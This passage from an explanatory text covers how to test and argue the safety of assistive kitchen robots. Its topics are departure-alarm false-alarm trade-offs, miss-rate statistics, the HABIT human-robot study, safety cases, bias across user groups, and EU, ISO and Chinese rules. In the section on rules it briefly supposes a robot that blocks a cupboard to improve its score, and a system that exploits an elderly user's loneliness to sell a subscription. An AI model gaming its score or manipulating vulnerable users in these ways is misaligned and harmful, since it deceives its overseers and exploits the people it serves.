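Suppose 1 in 100 visits contains a departure, the alarm catches every departure in time, and the robot is about to fill the kettle. If the robot responds by waiting, it avoids wrong help worth −2 when the person is leaving, and gives up correct help worth 1 when the alarm is false. The alarm then breaks even at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, so at 5 per cent it would do more harm than good. If the robot asks instead, it saves 1.9 when the person is leaving and loses only 0.1 when the alarm is false. This raises the break-even rate to 19 per cent, so an alarm with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would do more good than harm.

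The failures in the simulation only wasted time. If a person's departure from the model could end with a scalded hand, the benefit of detecting it would be far larger, and many more false alarms would be acceptable. A reviewer should therefore ask what the robot does after an alarm before deciding how many false alarms to allow.

### The test procedure

Developers often test a learned model on a random fifth of their recordings, which is too easy a test for a departure alarm. If 50 of 1,000 recorded visits show someone pacing on the phone, about 40 of those will end up in the training data, and the test will measure how well the system recognises familiar behaviour. The tester should instead withhold all 50, train the system on the rest, and see how it responds to pacing. They can then repeat this for other kinds of behaviour, such as searching for a lost object. Naik and colleagues' study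 of partners that changed their behaviour did not include such a test.

The tester should also insert departures and sensor faults at known moments, either into recordings or in a simulation. For example, they could splice a walk to the door onto an approach to the kettle, freeze the camera for a second, or shift the person's recorded position by 30 centimetres. Because they know when each change began, they can measure exactly how long the monitor takes to detect it. They can check that the robot does not revise its user model when the camera freezes. The test also needs plenty of behaviour that is unusual but covered by the model, such as detours round a chair, to find out how often the monitor raises a false alarm.

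Tests with people come last and begin with a slow arm and a stop button within reach. They are necessary because a person in a recording cannot react to the robot.

| Who plays the user | What the test can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Exact delays, and the rate of rare misses, since thousands of runs take little effort | Whether people behave like the simulation |
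| Scripted actors | Whether the sensors, alarm and arm work together around a real body | How often people depart from the model, and what they do without a script |
| Ordinary users | False alarms per hour, time lost, and how people adapt to the robot over weeks | The miss rate, unless somebody checks the recordings for departures that set off no alarm |

Tests with simulated users provide the weakest evidence when the simulated behaviour comes from the same formula as the user model, because the test then assumes what it is supposed to check. Testing with ordinary users avoids this problem, but they rarely depart from the model. If they did so once per 100 visits, a household with 20 visits a day would need 300 days to produce 60 departures. Actors could produce that many in a day or two.

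### What a perfect score is worth

If the alarm catches all 60 departures in 60 independent trials, its true miss rate may still be about 5 per cent. An alarm that misses a share m of departures gets through 60 trials without a miss with probability

(1 − m)^60

A monitor with a miss rate of 4.9 per cent has a 0.05 probability of getting through 60 trials without a miss. A tester who sees no misses in 60 trials can therefore rule out miss rates above 4.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. When there are no misses, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a miss rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 trials, and 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. A single miss in 60 trials raises the limit to 7.7 per cent.

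The trials also have to be independent and test the relevant behaviour. Sixty trials with one actor mainly show how the alarm works for that actor, and sixty trials of someone pacing on the phone provide no evidence about falls.

Published tests are often smaller than this. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a monitor that detected 15 of 18 task failures in 40 trials on a real robot, with no false triggers. Thirteen of the 15 recovery attempts that followed succeeded. These results are useful, but if the failures were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as 38 per cent. False triggers could still occur in about 7 per cent of trials, which would mean more than one a day in the kitchen.

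### Robots trained around people

Most recordings used to train robot arms contain no people apart from the operator. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected 10,563 recordings (164 hours) in which a person shares the workspace. The person works with the robot on a task, does a separate job beside it, or directs it by pointing and other cues. The researchers then trained two existing models on the recordings. Both models turn camera images and instructions directly into arm movements.

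Neither model has a separate user model or alarm. The tests therefore measure how well learned behaviour around people carries over to new conditions, and not whether a monitor detects a departure. A trial counted as a success only if the robot handled the objects correctly, acted at the right time or on the right cue, and did not collide with the person or anything they held. These are the results for the better model, with 20 trials per task and condition:

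| What changed | Task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing in new colours | Average of six tasks | 75.8% | 65.0% |
| New people with different builds | Average of six tasks | 75.8% | 64.2% |
| New background | Sorting waste | 65% | 65% |
| New background | Storing food | 70% | 65% |
| Two people instead of one | Sorting waste | 65% | 65% |

Most of the extra failures came from handling objects. The robots still gave way to people about as well as before, but they followed pointing gestures less reliably when the person's build was unfamiliar.

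A reviewer who looked only at the unchanged success rate in the last row would miss the most important result, which is that the robot had two collisions when it worked with two people. These occurred in 46 conflicts, meaning moments when someone's arm entered the space where the robot was working. With one person, the robot had given way in all 43 recorded conflicts. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at once, which never occurred in the training recordings because each contained only one person. Two collisions are too few to prove that the second person caused the difference.

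The people in Song and colleagues' tests followed a protocol, which in the waste task fixed the order in which they picked things up. The tests therefore provide reasonable evidence about new clothes and backgrounds, but little about someone who abandons the task or does something strange.

How the robot withdraws also depends on what its operators demonstrated. In an early version of the waste task, operators paused the arm when a person reached in, and the trained robot often hit people. When the operators pulled the arm back instead, the robot learned to do the same. Training can also make a robot wait too long. In the food task, a robot trained only on recordings with people waited for a pointing gesture even when nobody was there. Adding recordings made without people solved this.

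### A safety argument in two branches

Tests alone cannot cover everything people do. Jha and colleagues cite estimates that it would take hundreds of millions to tens of billions of miles of driving to prove that a self-driving car is acceptably safe. Engineers therefore write a safety case, a structured argument supported by documented evidence.

For their architecture, which predicts sensor readings and treats large errors as surprises, Jha and colleagues outline an argument with two branches:

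- When prediction errors are small, the model is safe to act on.
- When prediction errors are large, the system's response keeps the model safe to act on.

A model is safe to act on if every action that is safe according to the model is also safe in the world, even if the model is inaccurate. If a kitchen robot's model overestimates a person's reach by half a metre, the robot only stays further away, but if the model underestimates it by half a metre, the robot could hit the person's hand.

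The main threat to the first branch is a fault that affects a range of situations for a long time. The software might fail to detect certain objects, place everything ten feet too far to the left, or mistake stop signs for something else. Jha and colleagues propose looking for such faults in simulation. The tester generates a world, feeds images of it to the perception software, and compares the model the software builds with the simulated world. They think a few million simulated miles, some with rain or fog, might be enough, because this test does not have to find extremely rare accidents.

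The second branch divides surprises by cause and has to show that the response to each is safe. The computer platform has to handle hardware faults. While the system ignores a misleading sensor, it can carry the last good values forward for a few frames, which assumes that the world changes smoothly, or rely on other sensors, which assumes that different kinds of sensor do not fail together.

Both branches are harder to defend when the model describes a person. A wrong user model can predict well for months, for example if someone avoids the cupboard only because the robot's arm hangs beside it. A reviewer should therefore ask for tests that move the robot or change the room. Carrying the last values forward is also riskier for a hand than for a car, because a hand can reverse direction within a fraction of a second.

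### The blind spot that causes no surprise

The largest gap in the argument is a fault that the model and the sensors share, as in Jha and colleagues' example of a car that cannot detect red cars. If the kitchen robot's camera software fails to detect people in wheelchairs, the monitor raises no alarm and the robot's own records show no misses.

The reviewer needs a reference that does not depend on the robot's perception, such as marks on the floor and someone to count the people, so a second camera running the same software would not help. The reviewer could ask people to stand, kneel and sit in a wheelchair at marked positions, then compare the robot's list of people with the true list. The calculation for 60 trials applies to each posture separately.

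Jha and colleagues say a critical next step is to establish that surprises always occur when they should, and suggest deliberately corrupting the interpreted sensor data or the simulated world. In the kitchen, a tester could delete the person from the camera's output while the laser scanner still detects them, and the alarm should go off. If the tester deletes the person from both sensors' output, comparing the model with the sensors cannot reveal the fault.

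Protection then has to come from something simpler that works without recognising a person, such as a switch that stops the arm on contact. Jha and colleagues support independent monitors of this kind, with their own sensors and conventional software, as a last defence. They also warn that such a monitor can interfere with a sensible plan. For example, a lane-keeping function might steer a car back towards a cyclist when the main system was giving the cyclist plenty of room.

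### Whom the envelope fits

A user model built from one group's behaviour can make another group's ordinary behaviour look like a departure from the model. Someone with a walking frame may pause every few steps and turn in a wide arc. A visitor may stand further from other people than members of the household do. If the model does not include such habits, the robot will keep withdrawing from the people who have them.

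An overall false-alarm rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose people who walk unaided make 90 per cent of the visits and set off a false alarm on 3 per cent of them. People with walking frames make the other 10 per cent, and their false-alarm rate is 23 per cent. The overall rate is then 5 per cent, as the designer intended, but people with walking frames set off false alarms nearly eight times as often as people who walk unaided.

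A separate threshold for each person would even out the false-alarm rates between people. Conformal prediction would need at least 19 recorded visits from each person to set a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and the robot would not have to ask about anyone's disability. But a higher threshold for someone with a walking frame would also delay the alarm when that person really is in trouble. Improving the model's predictions of how that person moves is better, because it can reduce false alarms without delaying real ones.

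The clearest evidence of unequal errors comes from the earlier step of detecting people. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites studies in which pedestrian detectors missed children more often than adults, and people with darker skin more often than others. This is worse than a false alarm because a robot that doesn't detect someone has no signal to keep away from them. In the HABIT tests, new people with different builds lowered the average success rate by nearly 12 percentage points, but there were so few people that the effect of build is hard to separate from that of individual habits. For alarms based on user models, measured false-alarm rates by disability, age or culture are hard to find, so a reviewer should ask the developer to measure them.

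Moving a robot can create the same problem. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that switches from working with staff to patients, which changes both the data and what the data mean. They also stress that unfamiliar behaviour is not necessarily unsafe. If a patient moves differently from the staff, the robot may only need to predict the patient's movements better.

Rushby and Sanchez (2018), in *Technology and Consciousness*, suggest checking models of other people's minds for bias by repeating certain judgements under different assumptions about the person and requiring the same result. A tester could replay one set of recorded steps with the person labelled as 30 and then as 80, and check that the robot is equally willing to answer a question or hand over a knife. Somebody has to decide which judgements should stay the same, because the robot may reasonably allow for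 different walking speeds at the two ages.

### What the rules require

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation where such harm is likely. These bans would probably not cover a robot that blocks a cupboard to improve its score, because the harm is small, but they might cover one that exploits an elderly user's loneliness to sell an expensive subscription.

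The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, whoever deploys an emotion recognition system has to tell the people exposed to it. The definition also covers systems that infer intentions from biometric data, which can include physical and behavioural characteristics, so designers of robots that infer intentions from faces or movements should check whether this duty applies to them.

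Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, machinery that works with some autonomy and whose behaviour can evolve must respond to people appropriately and communicate what it is going to do and why. An outside body must also assess safety components that use machine learning and have such evolving behaviour. This could include a learned departure alarm if the robot's safety depends on it, but would not include a fixed cumulative-sum test.

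ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, dates from 2014, and its replacement was still awaiting formal approval in June 2026. The replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal, professional and commercial service robots, including the conditions for physical contact with people, but excludes industrial and medical uses. DIN's *Robotics* (2024), the German listing of the draft, shows the title change from "personal care robots" to "service robots". According to a separate ISO working draft from April 2026 on requirements common to industrial and service robots, people of any age or ability may use service robots. A test with healthy adult employees would therefore cover only some of the intended users.

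In December 2025, China's internet regulator published a draft of the country's 2026 rules on human-like interaction services. The draft would have required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene when either became extreme. If a user spoke of suicide, a human would have had to take over the conversation. The draft was aimed at services that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally, so it would matter more for a talking companion robot than for an arm that fills kettles. Under such a rule, a companion robot's provider would need a user model that recognises distress, and would have to test how often the model missed it.
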